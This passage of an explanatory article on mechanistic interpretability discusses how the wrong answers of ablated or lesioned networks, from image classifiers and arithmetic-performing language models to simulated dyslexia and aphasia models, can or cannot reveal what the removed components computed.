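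Both versions of the baseline can discard true effects along with false ones. In the automobile example, the low roof did separate automobiles from trucks, but the baseline discards the effect of removing it because the new answer, "truck", was already the runner-up. Researchers can recover some of these effects by choosing inputs for which the two explanations predict different errors. If ablation A also turns cats into dogs when the runner-up was "horse", a fall in the cat logit alone can't explain the change.

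### Damage of the same size at the same place

Departures from the runner-up don't prove that the component's own computation mattered, because random damage also causes some. How many it causes probably depends on where the damage enters the network. A size-matched null, which applies random damage of the same size as the ablation, measures this directly. Kousar and Zia built such nulls for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that mixes Mamba and attention blocks, and tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

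The ablation replaced a block's output x with its average x̄ over 256 reference images, which is the same as adding the vector Δ = x̄ − x to the output. The shuffled null adds the same numbers in a different order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0.5, 0), the null might add (0, 3, −1, 0.5). The two vectors have the same length and are added at the same point, but the shuffled one is no longer aligned with what the block computed. A second null keeps large values in their original channels and flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, which might give (−3, −1, 0.5, 0).

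The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points. A positive value means the real ablation does more harm. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points from 82.19%. Ten shuffled nulls at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the content effect was −0.16. An ordinary ablation study would have identified this block as the most important.

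Across all 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal, so Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points either way, after a pilot but before the main runs. The whole interval fell within that margin. The sign-flip null gave nearly the same average, −0.005. Only one block did significantly more damage than its shuffled nulls, by 0.19 points.

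They ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks to check that it could detect content. DeiT-Small works at one resolution throughout, while Swin-T reduces the resolution in stages, as MambaVision does. Ablating DeiT-Small's second attention layer caused a drop of 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the null, a content effect of 4.2. The largest positive content effect in Swin-T was 1.0.

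| Model | Blocks tested | Mean fall in accuracy (points) | Ablation significantly worse | Null significantly worse | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 12 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 12 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 15 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 12 | 1.66 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 12 | 2.10 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

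The content share is the typical size of the content effects divided by the typical size of the damage, with a correction for noise. Dividing by the damage matters because a block whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. MambaVision-T and Swin-T have similar content shares for accuracy, so MambaVision-T stands out mainly because losing any one block does little harm. The average content effect across blocks can also mislead. Swin-T's average was only +0.07 because positive and negative effects partly cancelled.

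A null can also do unusual damage of its own. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled null caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation only a 1.4-point drop, possibly because shuffling moves large values into channels that are normally small. The null matches the ablation's size and place but not its direction, so a positive content effect may arise partly because later layers are especially sensitive to that direction.

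MambaVision's blocks may still compute something useful. On images with added noise, ablating the first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null did, and removing all the blocks of one type together did far more harm than matched nulls. But on clean images, the damage from ablating a single block mostly depends on where the perturbation enters. A perturbation of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 points at one Mamba block. The attention blocks come later in each stage, so either their type or their depth could explain the difference.

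Controls in ablation studies of language models tend to match the number of components removed rather than the size of the perturbation. Li and Subramani matched both the number and the type of components. They found that removing another task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

### A null for destinations

Kousar and Zia measured accuracy, the rank of the true class and confidence, but not which wrong answers replaced the right ones. For the most damaging block, the average of log(1 + rank) rose by 0.0238 under the real ablation and by 0.0235 and 0.0229 under the two nulls. These increases are very close, but the errors could still have differed. For example, the model could have labelled cats as dogs under the real ablation and as ships under the nulls.

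To compare which wrong answers the model gives, researchers would have to save its answer to every image under the real ablation and under each null perturbation. They would then compare the new errors, ideally only on images whose answers change under both. A perturbation that causes more errors also overturns answers with larger margins, and the runners-up on those images may follow a different pattern. Researchers could instead weaken the more damaging perturbation until both cause the same number of errors, but the two would then no longer match in size.

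Several nulls are needed to test whether the real ablation's destinations differ from the nulls' by more than the nulls' differ from each other. In Swin-T's first block, the measured content effect on accuracy was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten. Destinations would probably vary more than accuracy, because they divide the same errors among many classes.

The small number of errors also seriously limits what can be measured. MambaVision-T's average drop of 0.34 points is a net loss of 170 correct answers out of 50,000. That is about one image for every six of the 1,000 classes, so a full confusion table would be almost empty. The share of new errors that go to the runner-up, or that stay within a superclass, would be much easier to estimate. DeiT-Small's second layer would suit a detailed table better, because ablating it reduces the number of correct answers by about 4,800,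 or nearly five per class.

### When the inserted value picks the answer

Comparing an ablation with other damage of the same size can't fix an experiment in which the replacement value itself causes the wrong answer. Li and Janson give a minimal example with two inputs, two labels and a component that carries all the information about which input is present. Without that information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the second input while the model processes the first, the model gives the second input's label with certainty. The inserted value gives the model false information, which harms its answer more than having no information would.

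The five-class example shows what this does to a table of errors. Suppose a component adds 6 to the logit of whichever class it detects, and the researcher replaces its output on the cat photograph:

| Value inserted | cat | dog | horse | lorry | ship | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Zero | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | dog |
| Mean over equal numbers of each class | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | dog |
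| Output on a horse photograph | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | horse |
| Output on a lorry photograph | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | lorry |
| Output on a ship photograph | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | ship |

Zero and mean ablation always give "dog" here. Resampling always gives the donor's class, so if donors were drawn equally from all five classes, the errors would spread evenly over the four wrong answers. A researcher might describe the repeated "dog" errors as a substitution and the evenly spread errors as general damage, although the component and the photograph are the same. Mean ablation gives "dog" because the reference set is balanced across classes. If 90% of its photographs were ships and the other classes shared the rest equally, ship would score 5.4 and dog 5.15, so the model would answer "ship".

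A simple precaution is to record the donor's class on every run. If the wrong answer changes from "horse" to "ship" when the donor changes from a horse to a ship, it comes from the donor. If it stays "dog" whether the donor is a horse, a lorry or a ship, the donor's class can't be the explanation.

Resampling also makes a larger change than mean ablation, by a factor of about √2, because the difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of one output's distance from the mean. Kousar and Zia found that the two methods ranked MambaVision-T's blocks almost identically, but resampling was significantly more damaging in seven of the 12. The choice of reference images also mattered. With enlarged input images, the mean content effect was 0.23 points when they recomputed the averages, but it vanished when they reused averages from the smaller images.

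The values that replace damaged weights sometimes make little difference. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports damaging the weights of a small language model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, and testing it on 20 prompts. The contrast between two kinds of lesion stayed much the same whether the damaged weights were set to zero or to the average of their matrix. But those averages were tiny compared with the weights they replaced, so the two methods inserted nearly the same values. Averages taken by row or column made the generated text more variable.

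Optimal ablation limits false evidence by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output, and prove that no other full ablation can have a lower average loss. A method that inserts random values has a loss equal to the average of the losses from the constants it might insert, and that average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

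The guarantee covers only average loss, so it doesn't determine which wrong answer the model gives. Li and Janson acknowledge that every available value may still convey some information to the model. An unbalanced set of inputs could also pull the constant towards favouring the most common answer, because such a constant would keep most outputs close to the originals. Even an ablation that inserts no evidence leaves the rest of the model's evidence in place. In the example above, that evidence favours "dog", the runner-up, so the better an ablation avoids inserting evidence, the more its errors may resemble the runner-up baseline.

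## Can the kind of wrong answer show what the removed part did?

A wrong answer is little evidence of what an ablation removed if it was already the model's second most likely answer before the ablation. Errors are more informative when different kinds of damage should lead to different wrong answers. Addition is a good task for this because a wrong sum can be about the right size but end in the wrong digit, or end in the right digit but be far too large.

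### How a language model can add with waves

Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and colleagues used addition this way in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained the language model GPT-2-XL further on adding two numbers, each up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. The model gives a logit to every possible answer from 0 to 520, and those logits form a curve along the number line. A Fourier transform splits this curve into waves with different periods (the distance from one peak to the next).

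For a sum of 108, a wave with period 2 raises the logit of every even number and lowers that of every odd one. A wave with period 10 favours 98, 108, 118 and all other numbers ending in 8. A wave with period 520 has a single broad peak. Its height is 1 at 108 and still cos(2π/520) ≈ 0.9999 at 109, so it hardly separates the two. Long waves (low frequencies) therefore carry the rough size of the answer, and short waves (high frequencies) carry its last digit. The researchers set the boundary at a period of 10.4, so the period-10 wave counts as short.

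They then removed one group of waves at a time with a filter. The filter replaces a module's output with the nearest vector that contributes nothing to the chosen waves in the number logits. In effect, this is zero ablation of some directions in the output instead of the whole output. Accuracy depended on both the waves and the module:

| Waves removed | From attention modules | From MLP blocks | From both |
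|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model relied mainly on its MLP blocks for the long waves and on attention for the short waves. The MLP blocks must also supply some short waves, because removing short waves from both the MLP blocks and attention did much more harm than removing them from attention alone.

Removing the long waves from the MLP blocks made the model's answers wrong by multiples of 10, while removing the short waves from attention made them wrong by less than 6.

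### The sum 15 + 93 without long or short waves

An invented model with only three waves shows why. Its long wave has period 520 and peaks at 111 instead of 108, since real models also place their long waves imprecisely. Its two short waves, with periods 10 and 2, peak exactly at 108:

z(n) = 10 cos(2π(n − 111)/520) + cos(2π(n − 108)/10) + cos(2π(n − 108)/2)

| Possible answer to 15 + 93 | 98 | 108 | 111 | 118 | 158 | 208 |
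|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long wave | 9.88 | 9.99 | 10.00 | 9.96 | 8.43 | 3.88 |
| Short waves | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.31 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Logit | 11.88 | 11.99 | 8.69 | 11.96 | 10.43 | 5.88 |

The intact model answers 108. Without the short waves, it answers 111, which is off by 3. Without the long wave, all the numbers ending in 8 tie, and the small influences that remain determine which one the model picks. It might answer 118 or 208, but the last digit will be right.

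The same arithmetic explains a common error in intact models. If the long wave peaked at 115, the three waves together would favour 118, and the model would be off by 10. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of the errors made by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, were multiples of 10, as were 73% of those made by the smaller Phi-2.

A version of GPT-2-XL trained on the sums from random starting weights, with no earlier training on text, never developed the short waves. It got 94.4% of the sums right, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct one. So a network that lacks short waves for a reason other than ablation also makes small errors.

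### Why opposite errors are better evidence than two accuracy drops

Accuracy fell to 35.9% under one filter and to 78.4% under the other. The errors strongly suggest that the filters did different kinds of harm, which the accuracy figures alone would not show. One filter produced errors smaller than 6 and the other produced errors that were multiples of 10, so the two sets of errors don't overlap.

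More damage can sometimes change the kind of error, as it did in the lesioned picture-naming model. The filters could be used to test this for addition. Removing the short waves from both kinds of module lowered accuracy to 27.1%, a larger drop than removing the long waves from the MLP blocks caused. If the errors were also small, the amount of damage couldn't explain the difference. But the study describes the errors for only two of the six filter settings, and not for this one.

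Part of the result also follows from the design of the filters. A filter that deletes whatever separates 108 from 109 in the logits is bound to damage the last digit. But the design didn't determine where the waves came from. Removing the long waves from attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and removing the short waves from the MLP blocks lowered it by 1.6, and neither result was guaranteed by how the filters were defined.

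### What later work changed

Later studies support the split between long and short waves, but not the split between MLP blocks and attention. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J and two other language models, none specially trained in addition, represent a number by its size and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 15 sits at 5, and adding 93 turns the hand another 3 places to 8.

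In GPT-J, the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 did most of this adding, and later MLP blocks turned the result into logits. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 mainly carried the two numbers to the place where the model adds them, and five passed the sum to the output. Only the remaining four might have helped with the addition itself.

This suggests another explanation for the small errors in GPT-2-XL. Attention may only deliver the last digits of 15 and 93 to the MLP blocks, rather than compute the last digit of the sum. The sum would then come out slightly wrong if those digits never arrived. So an error of 3 can show that information about the last digit was lost, but not whether the damaged part computed or transported it. The two models differ in size and training, so they may also divide these tasks differently between attention and the MLP blocks.

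*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. The MLP block in layer 18 contains 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the block) that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. In this model, then, the same MLP block supplies both long and short waves.

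Llama uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain sums. Two of them have period 2, one for odd results and one for even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. If the right answer is July, June and August become more likely. This matches the small errors in GPT-2-XL, though they measured probabilities rather than changed answers.

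### Errors that count against the obvious explanation

The transformer in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* solves Sudoku puzzles. Its last MLP block contains 91 neurons that each become active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. If such a neuron supplies that digit, ablating it should make the model put a wrong digit in that cell.

But the probability moved to the other legal placement, which was in a different cell. The neuron's effect on the logits explains why. When active, it adds about 3 to the logits of all nine digits in its cell, and by then the right digit already leads the other eight in 98.8% of cases. The neuron therefore promotes the cell, and earlier layers choose the digit. The researchers didn't count final answers, so where the probability went is an inference from the model's roughly even split between the two cells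 before the ablation.

Ablating an attention head in the same model made particular illegal moves more likely, whereas ablating the neuron favoured a different legal move. The head reads columns 4 to 6 of the grid. Replacing its output with an average raised the logits of illegal moves in those columns (ones that would repeat a digit) by 1.43 on average. It lowered the logits of such moves in the comparison columns by 0.17.

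In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to repeat the sounds of 30,000 English words, and it learned all of them. Setting a single unit, unit 49, to zero produced error rates of up to 80%, with most errors on long words. The network got the beginning of the word right but stopped early, repeating "fishing" as "fish" and leaving the last sound off "framework". A loss of memory for sounds would also hurt long words most, but it should lead to wrong or missing sounds throughout the word.

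Ablating unit 31 produced other errors, in which the network replaced sounds or switched the order of vowels. Dager and colleagues also trained ten more networks from different random starting weights. In each one, ablating the most damaging unit again made the network stop early, so the result wasn't specific to the first network. However, every word in the training data ends with an end marker, so that marker is a plausible default answer. Random damage of the same size would show how often the network stops early regardless of which part is damaged.

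Sometimes a wrong answer rules out one explanation but doesn't clearly support another. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of a different colour and name the ink colour. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave a two-word version to InternVL 3.5 4B, a model that takes both images and text, and ablated a group of features in layers 24 and 25. Errors on the second word rose from 17.5% to 59.2% when its ink and meaning conflicted but those of the first word matched. When both words had a conflict, errors rose from 2.5% to 20.8%. The ablation barely affected performance on words whose ink and meaning matched.

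These figures suggest that the features stop the model from answering with the written word instead of the ink colour. If that were all they did, the model should answer "green" after the ablation when it sees the word "green" in red ink. But it sometimes repeated the word "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before. The standard instructions use the word "ink" four times, so the model may have fallen back on copying from them. That would fit Hu's view that the features have some general function beyond this task. There is no count of how often "ink" appeared, so these answers may be only a few of the new errors.

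### A default that was named in advance

Khemais's small transformers look up a key in a list, either as it stands or after decoding it. The ablated network was wrong 93% of the time, but its answers may have varied from input to input. Suppose the list pairs red with 7, blue with 2 and green with 5, and the code turns "red" into "blue". If the marker means the key should be used as it stands, the right answer is 7, but a network that decodes the key anyway will answer 2. We can therefore work out in advance, for each input, which answer this mistake would produce. A network that picked at random from the two wrong values in the list would give that answer only half the time.

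Which mistake the network makes is weaker evidence about the removed part. Give each input a score that is positive if the network uses the key as it stands and negative if it decodes it. Take two inputs with the same right answer, one plain with a score of g_A and one coded with a score of g_B. If an ablation removes the whole difference between them and nothing else, both end up with the average score:

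(g_A + g_B) / 2

With scores of 6 and −4, the average is 1, so the network uses both keys as they stand and gets the coded one wrong. With scores of 4 and −6, the average is −1, so it decodes both and gets the plain one wrong. The ablation removes the same kind of information in both cases, and the default depends on which original score was larger in magnitude.

Real networks only approximate this. Across 39 ablations, the two inputs of a pair both ended on the predicted side 44.5% of the time. In the clearest network, ablating the MLP block along with the head reversed the default, which can't happen under the simple formula if both ablations meet its conditions. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tested five versions of the IOI task on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found the collapse in most but not all of them.

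The errors are better evidence about which abilities survive. After the first MLP block was ablated in another small network trained on the same task, the network still answered 57% of the coded inputs correctly. In nearly all the other cases, it looked up the coded key without decoding it. Correct answers and this one mistake together made up 99.3% of all answers. The network could still look things up but had lost the ability to choose between the two rules.

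### The right kind of answer but the wrong fact

A language model that can no longer recall the capital of France might answer "London", which is wrong but still a capital. One explanation comes from *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which found that language models recall facts by adding up the contributions of several distinct mechanisms. No single mechanism is enough alone, but together they favour the right answer.

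Suppose, for illustration, that one mechanism responds to the word "capital" and another to the word "France":

| Contribution to the logit | Paris | London | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "capital" | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| From "France" | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 |

"Paris" isn't the top answer of either mechanism, but it scores highest when their contributions are added. Ablating the contribution from "France" makes the model answer "London", because the other mechanism still favors capitals. Ablating the contribution from "capital" makes it answer "French", which is related to France but isn't a capital.

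In this example, once the model had lost the name of the country, it would also answer "London" for Spain or Italy, because "London" is the most likely capital overall. "London" would be the model's default among capitals, not a substitute based on its likeness to Paris. A single answer of "London" could therefore be misleading, but testing many countries would reveal the default.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect with letters. The researchers asked a language model for the first letter of a word and ablated the group of features associated with that request. For the word "break", the model still ranked single letters highly, including K, E and A, which are all in "break". The model had kept the type of answer and the word but lost the information that it should pick the first letter. The evidence consists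 of examples of the model's highest-ranked answers, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

### Interchange interventions

In all these cases, the answer after ablation depends on whatever evidence the model has left, so it is hard to predict. An interchange intervention makes the answer easier to predict by inserting specific information. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, copies part of its internal state into a run on another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. The donor's influence on the answer is a nuisance in resample ablation, but here the researcher uses it to test rival hypotheses by choosing a donor for which they predict different answers.

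Often the copied part is a small set of directions. If R is a matrix whose columns are those directions, h the original state and h_donor the donor's state, the new state is

h_new = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh)

The new state matches the donor along the chosen directions and the original everywhere else.

Feucht and colleagues used this method to find out how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. It might also count directly around a circle of 12 months, without ever reaching 14. To decide between these, they copied the state from layer 18 into an ordinary addition prompt:

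| What the copied state contains | Expected answer in the addition prompt |
|---|---|
| The plain sum | 14 |
| A position on the circle of months | 2 |
| The name of the month | February |

In more than 60% of cases the model gave the sum or the sum plus 100, for example 14 or 114. It never answered with a month. The state also differed between sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both lead to September. Copying the state in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, made the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.

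The researchers trained the directions to transfer the right information within each task, so success within a task would be weak evidence. Success across tasks is stronger evidence, because they hadn't trained the directions for that. The answers with an extra 100 were a surprise. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never fills in the hundreds when it reasons about months, since the sums are always small, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

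The method can also locate the cause of an intact model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions like "what month is twenty months after October?". When the researchers copied the state from such failed questions into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly on the original question but failed to convert the sum into a month.

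### Three ways to find a name

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) applied this approach to how a language model retrieves a name from a list of statements. If the list includes "Ann loves pie" and the model is asked who loves pie, it could find "Ann" by her position in the list, by using the word "pie" to find the name that goes with it (called the lexical mechanism), or by following a direct pointer to "Ann" (called the reflexive mechanism).

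An invented pair of prompts shows how one intervention can separate all three. The original prompt reads "Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea, Joe loves jam, Sue loves ham. Who loves ham?", and the answer is "Sue". The donor prompt reads "Joe loves tea, Ann loves ham, Sue loves pie, Tim loves jam. Who loves tea?", and the answer is "Joe". The researcher copies the state the model uses to find the name from the donor into the original:

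| What the copied state contains | New answer |
|---|---|
| "The first person in the list" | Ann |
| "The person who goes with tea" | Tim |
| "Joe" | Joe |
| Nothing relevant | Sue |

Ablating the same state would be much less informative, because all three hypotheses predict more mistakes and none predicts which name the model will give.

Earlier studies had used short lists and found strong evidence that models rely on position. Across nine models and ten tasks, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists, and that models compensate with the other two mechanisms. A causal model that combined all three predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. No single mechanism would have described these probabilities well, so an experiment designed to find the one correct mechanism would have started from a false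 assumption.

An interchange intervention shows that a state can carry certain information, not that the model depends on it. In one of Khemais's networks, copying a single MLP block's output from one input's run into another's changed the answer in 85% of cases, but 57% of answers were still right when that block was ablated. Copying changes the model's score by the difference between the block's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation changes it by the block's whole contribution on one input.

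### When an error is good evidence

How much a wrong answer shows about the removed part depends on how likely that answer would be under other explanations. Suppose an ablated model adds 15 and 93 and gives a wrong answer that ends in 8, as the correct sum, 108, does. If the model has lost only the rough size of the sum, all its wrong answers should end in 8. If random damage has instead made every wrong answer from 0 to 520 equally likely, only 51 of the 520 would end in 8, so the observed error is about ten times as likely under the first explanation. But the damage might simply cause more of the model's usual errors. If those resemble GPT-J's, 93% of them would be off by a multiple of 10 anyway, and an answer ending in 8 would hardly favour either this explanation or the first.

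Small errors are much stronger evidence against this second rival explanation. At most 7% of GPT-J's usual errors could be smaller than 6, because the other 93% are multiples of 10. Each small error is therefore at least 14 times as likely if the model has lost the last digit as it is under the rival explanation. These ratios can't simply be multiplied together, because they apply GPT-J's error rates to a different model and errors on similar sums aren't independent. Still, they suggest that the small errors are the stronger half of the evidence from GPT-2-XL.

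The number of possible answers limits how well any experiment can separate its hypotheses. If the list had only two people, the four possibilities in the table of names would have to share two answers. In a task with just two answers, such as many versions of IOI, every explanation of an error predicts the same wrong answer.

A large choice of answers creates the opposite problem. A researcher who looks for a pattern afterwards will find one in almost any collection of errors, so it matters whether the prediction came first. Khemais defined the mistaken reading of each key before measuring how often it occurred, and Feucht and colleagues could work out "14" and "February" before copying anything. Researchers noticed the repeated "ink" only after the ablation. A fair test of what it means would be to replace "ink" in the instructions with another word, predict that the model will repeat the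 new word, and count how often it does.

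## Can the place of the damage be recovered from the errors?

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which part of a network they had removed and tried to work out what it did. Neuropsychologists usually work in the other direction, trying to infer which part of the language system a stroke damaged from the mistakes the person makes afterward. Researchers can test such inferences on artificial networks, because they know which part they damaged.

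### One lesion, two kinds of reading error

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read RIVER as "ocean", which is a semantic error because the two words are related in meaning. They also make visual errors, such as reading CAT as "cot", and mixed errors, such as reading CAT as "rat", which is close in both spelling and meaning. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, point out that virtually all known patients have the same variety of symptoms, and that nobody had a good explanation for this. If the brain handles spelling and meaning in different places, semantic and visual errors should come from damage to different sites, and many patients should make only one kind.

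Hinton and Shallice (1991) showed that a single lesion could cause both semantic and visual errors. They trained a recurrent network, which updates its own activity over several steps, to produce a word's meaning from its spelling. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) reports that Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network by cutting connections, removing units or adding noise to the units' activity.

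The explanation depends on attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that the network settles into. Each meaning the network has learned is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. Words with similar spellings start close together, even if their meanings are far apart. The network's recurrent connections then pull each word towards its own meaning.

In an invented example with only one dimension, two lesions in different places cause the same visual error. The meaning of "cat" lies at 0, the meaning of "cot" at 10, and the boundary between their basins at 5. The spelling CAT starts the network at 4, so it settles on "cat". If damage to the connections from spelling moves the starting point to 5.5, the network settles on "cot". It also settles on "cot" if damage to the recurrent connections leaves the starting point at 4 but moves the boundary to 3.5. Damage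 to the recurrent connections could just as well move the boundary between "cat" and "dog", which would cause a semantic error.

According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the network produces the core mix of errors, but with biases that depend on where the lesion is. Broadly, damage nearer the spelling units favoured visual errors and damage nearer the meaning units favoured semantic ones. A single error such as "cot" is therefore weak evidence of the lesion's site, but the proportions of each type across many errors may be more informative.

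Even a mix of semantic and visual errors doesn't prove that there is a lesion. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy people make both kinds of error when they try to read degraded words, and that an intact network does too when its input is degraded. The attractors exist before any damage, much as an image classifier's runner-up class does.

### Opposite deficits without separate modules

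Neuropsychologists give particular weight to opposite deficits. If one patient reads concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", and another patient does the reverse, a difference in difficulty between the two kinds of word can't explain both patients' errors. But this pattern may not be enough to show that the brain has a separate module for each kind.

In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) damaged a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings, with fewer semantic features for abstract words than for concrete ones. Most lesions impaired abstract words more, as in most people with deep dyslexia. But severe damage within the semantic system impaired concrete words more, as in a single patient known as CAV. A likely reason is that concrete words, having more features, benefit more from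 the recurrent connections that complete a meaning, and so are impaired more when those connections are removed.

Plaut used this result in 1995 to argue that opposite deficits don't require separate modules. The network had no part reserved for concrete or abstract words. Both kinds used the same connections but depended on them to different degrees. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size at the same site could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to hit, so it is risky to infer the site of damage from one patient.

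Despite this argument, the site of the damage can matter. LibreTexts' *Reading and Dyslexia in the Triangle Model* describes a network with pathways linking spelling, sound and meaning. Damaging these pathways simulates different types of acquired dyslexia. When a designer builds in separate routes, errors can help distinguish them. Nobody designs how a large language model divides functions among its parts, so researchers must test how much its errors depend on the site.

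### Matching 278 stroke survivors

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports a large set of such experiments. The model was LLaVA 1.6, which passes images to the language model Vicuna-13B, and its task was to name line drawings from a standard clinical test. The researchers left the image encoder alone and damaged one of the language model's 40 layers at a time. They selected a fraction of the layer's units at random and replaced each associated weight w with w × (1 + ε), where ε was random noise with a standard deviation σ between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe, since at σ = 1.5 about half of the affected weights change by more than their own size.

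A classifier sorted every answer into one of seven types. These are the six types of error, with the study's examples for a picture of a butterfly:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Semantic (related in meaning) | moth |
| Formal (a real word that sounds similar) | buttercup |
| Mixed (related in both ways) | dragonfly |
| Unrelated (another real word) | table |
| Neologism (not a word) | flitterfly |
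| No response | an empty answer, or a description instead of a name |

The damaged layer clearly affected the mix of errors. With half the units damaged, lesions in layers 0 to 9 mostly led to no response, semantic errors appeared mainly after lesions in layers 17 to 29, and neologisms were most common after strong noise in the last dozen layers. Early lesions were also far more harmful than late ones. Averaged over all damage strengths, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to layer 0 and 71.9% after damage to layer 39.

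The researchers then compared the lesioned models with 278 stroke survivors who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. For 97.8% of these people, they found a model lesion that matched at least six of the seven counts, and for 79.5% they found one that matched all seven.

For these figures, the researchers chose the best of 4,000 combinations of layer, fraction and noise for each person, trying each combination with 50 random selections of units. When they kept each person's best combination but took the median over the 50 selections, the share matched in at least six categories fell to 55.8%. A single combination drawn at random would match 13.4%. So the settings capture something about individual profiles, but much of the 97.8% depends on finding a set of units that happens to fit, which is Plaut's point about equal lesions.

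The criterion was also fairly loose. A count matched if it fell within a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary between two sittings of the test. For neologisms the tolerance was about 23 answers out of 175, while the average patient produced 14. A lesioned model that produced no neologisms would therefore match the average patient in that category.

The model's main failure was in reproducing formal errors. Patients with mostly formal errors made them on about 38% of pictures, but the model's rate peaked at 8.4%, at the most susceptible layer. Four of the six patients the search failed to match had this profile. The researchers think the model can't easily find real words by their sound, so damage that disturbs a word's form usually produces a neologism. If so, formal errors are rare wherever the damage is, because of how the intact model stores words.

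The search also matched the same person to quite different lesions in the model. For one patient, damaging 10% of layer 10 with weak noise fitted the errors, and so did damaging 30% of layer 34 with stronger noise. Reproducing someone's errors is therefore much easier than identifying the lesion that caused them.

### Training a network to find the lesion

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*. They lesioned the same model with 4,840 combinations of layer, fraction and noise, and recorded its answers to all 175 pictures. They then trained a small network, called an inverse model, to predict the lesion from the answers, using 3,389 combinations for training and 726 others for testing.

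The inverse model compresses its input to 64 numbers and makes three predictions from them. For the layer, it gives each of the 40 possibilities a score. For the fraction of units and the noise, it gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty s², and training minimises

½ [log s² + (y − μ)² / s²]

where y is the true value. A large s² reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate, but the first term makes it costly to use a large s² every time.

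Severity was partly recoverable. Across ten inverse models, the predictions explained 57% of the variation in the fraction of damaged units and 32% of the variation in noise. The inverse models identified the exact layer only 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and were within five layers 77.6% of the time, compared with 27.5%. About 9% of the combinations damaged no units and so had no layer to find, but excluding them would raise the exact-layer accuracy only to about 16%.

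Most of the information about the layer didn't come from the types of error. The full input had 166 measures, including the length and variety of the answers, the model's confidence and how close each answer was in meaning to the right one. Yang and colleagues also trained versions with less information:

| Input to the inverse model | Exact layer | Within five layers | Variation in damaged fraction explained |
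|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of the seven answer types | 4.9% | 35.1% | 55% |
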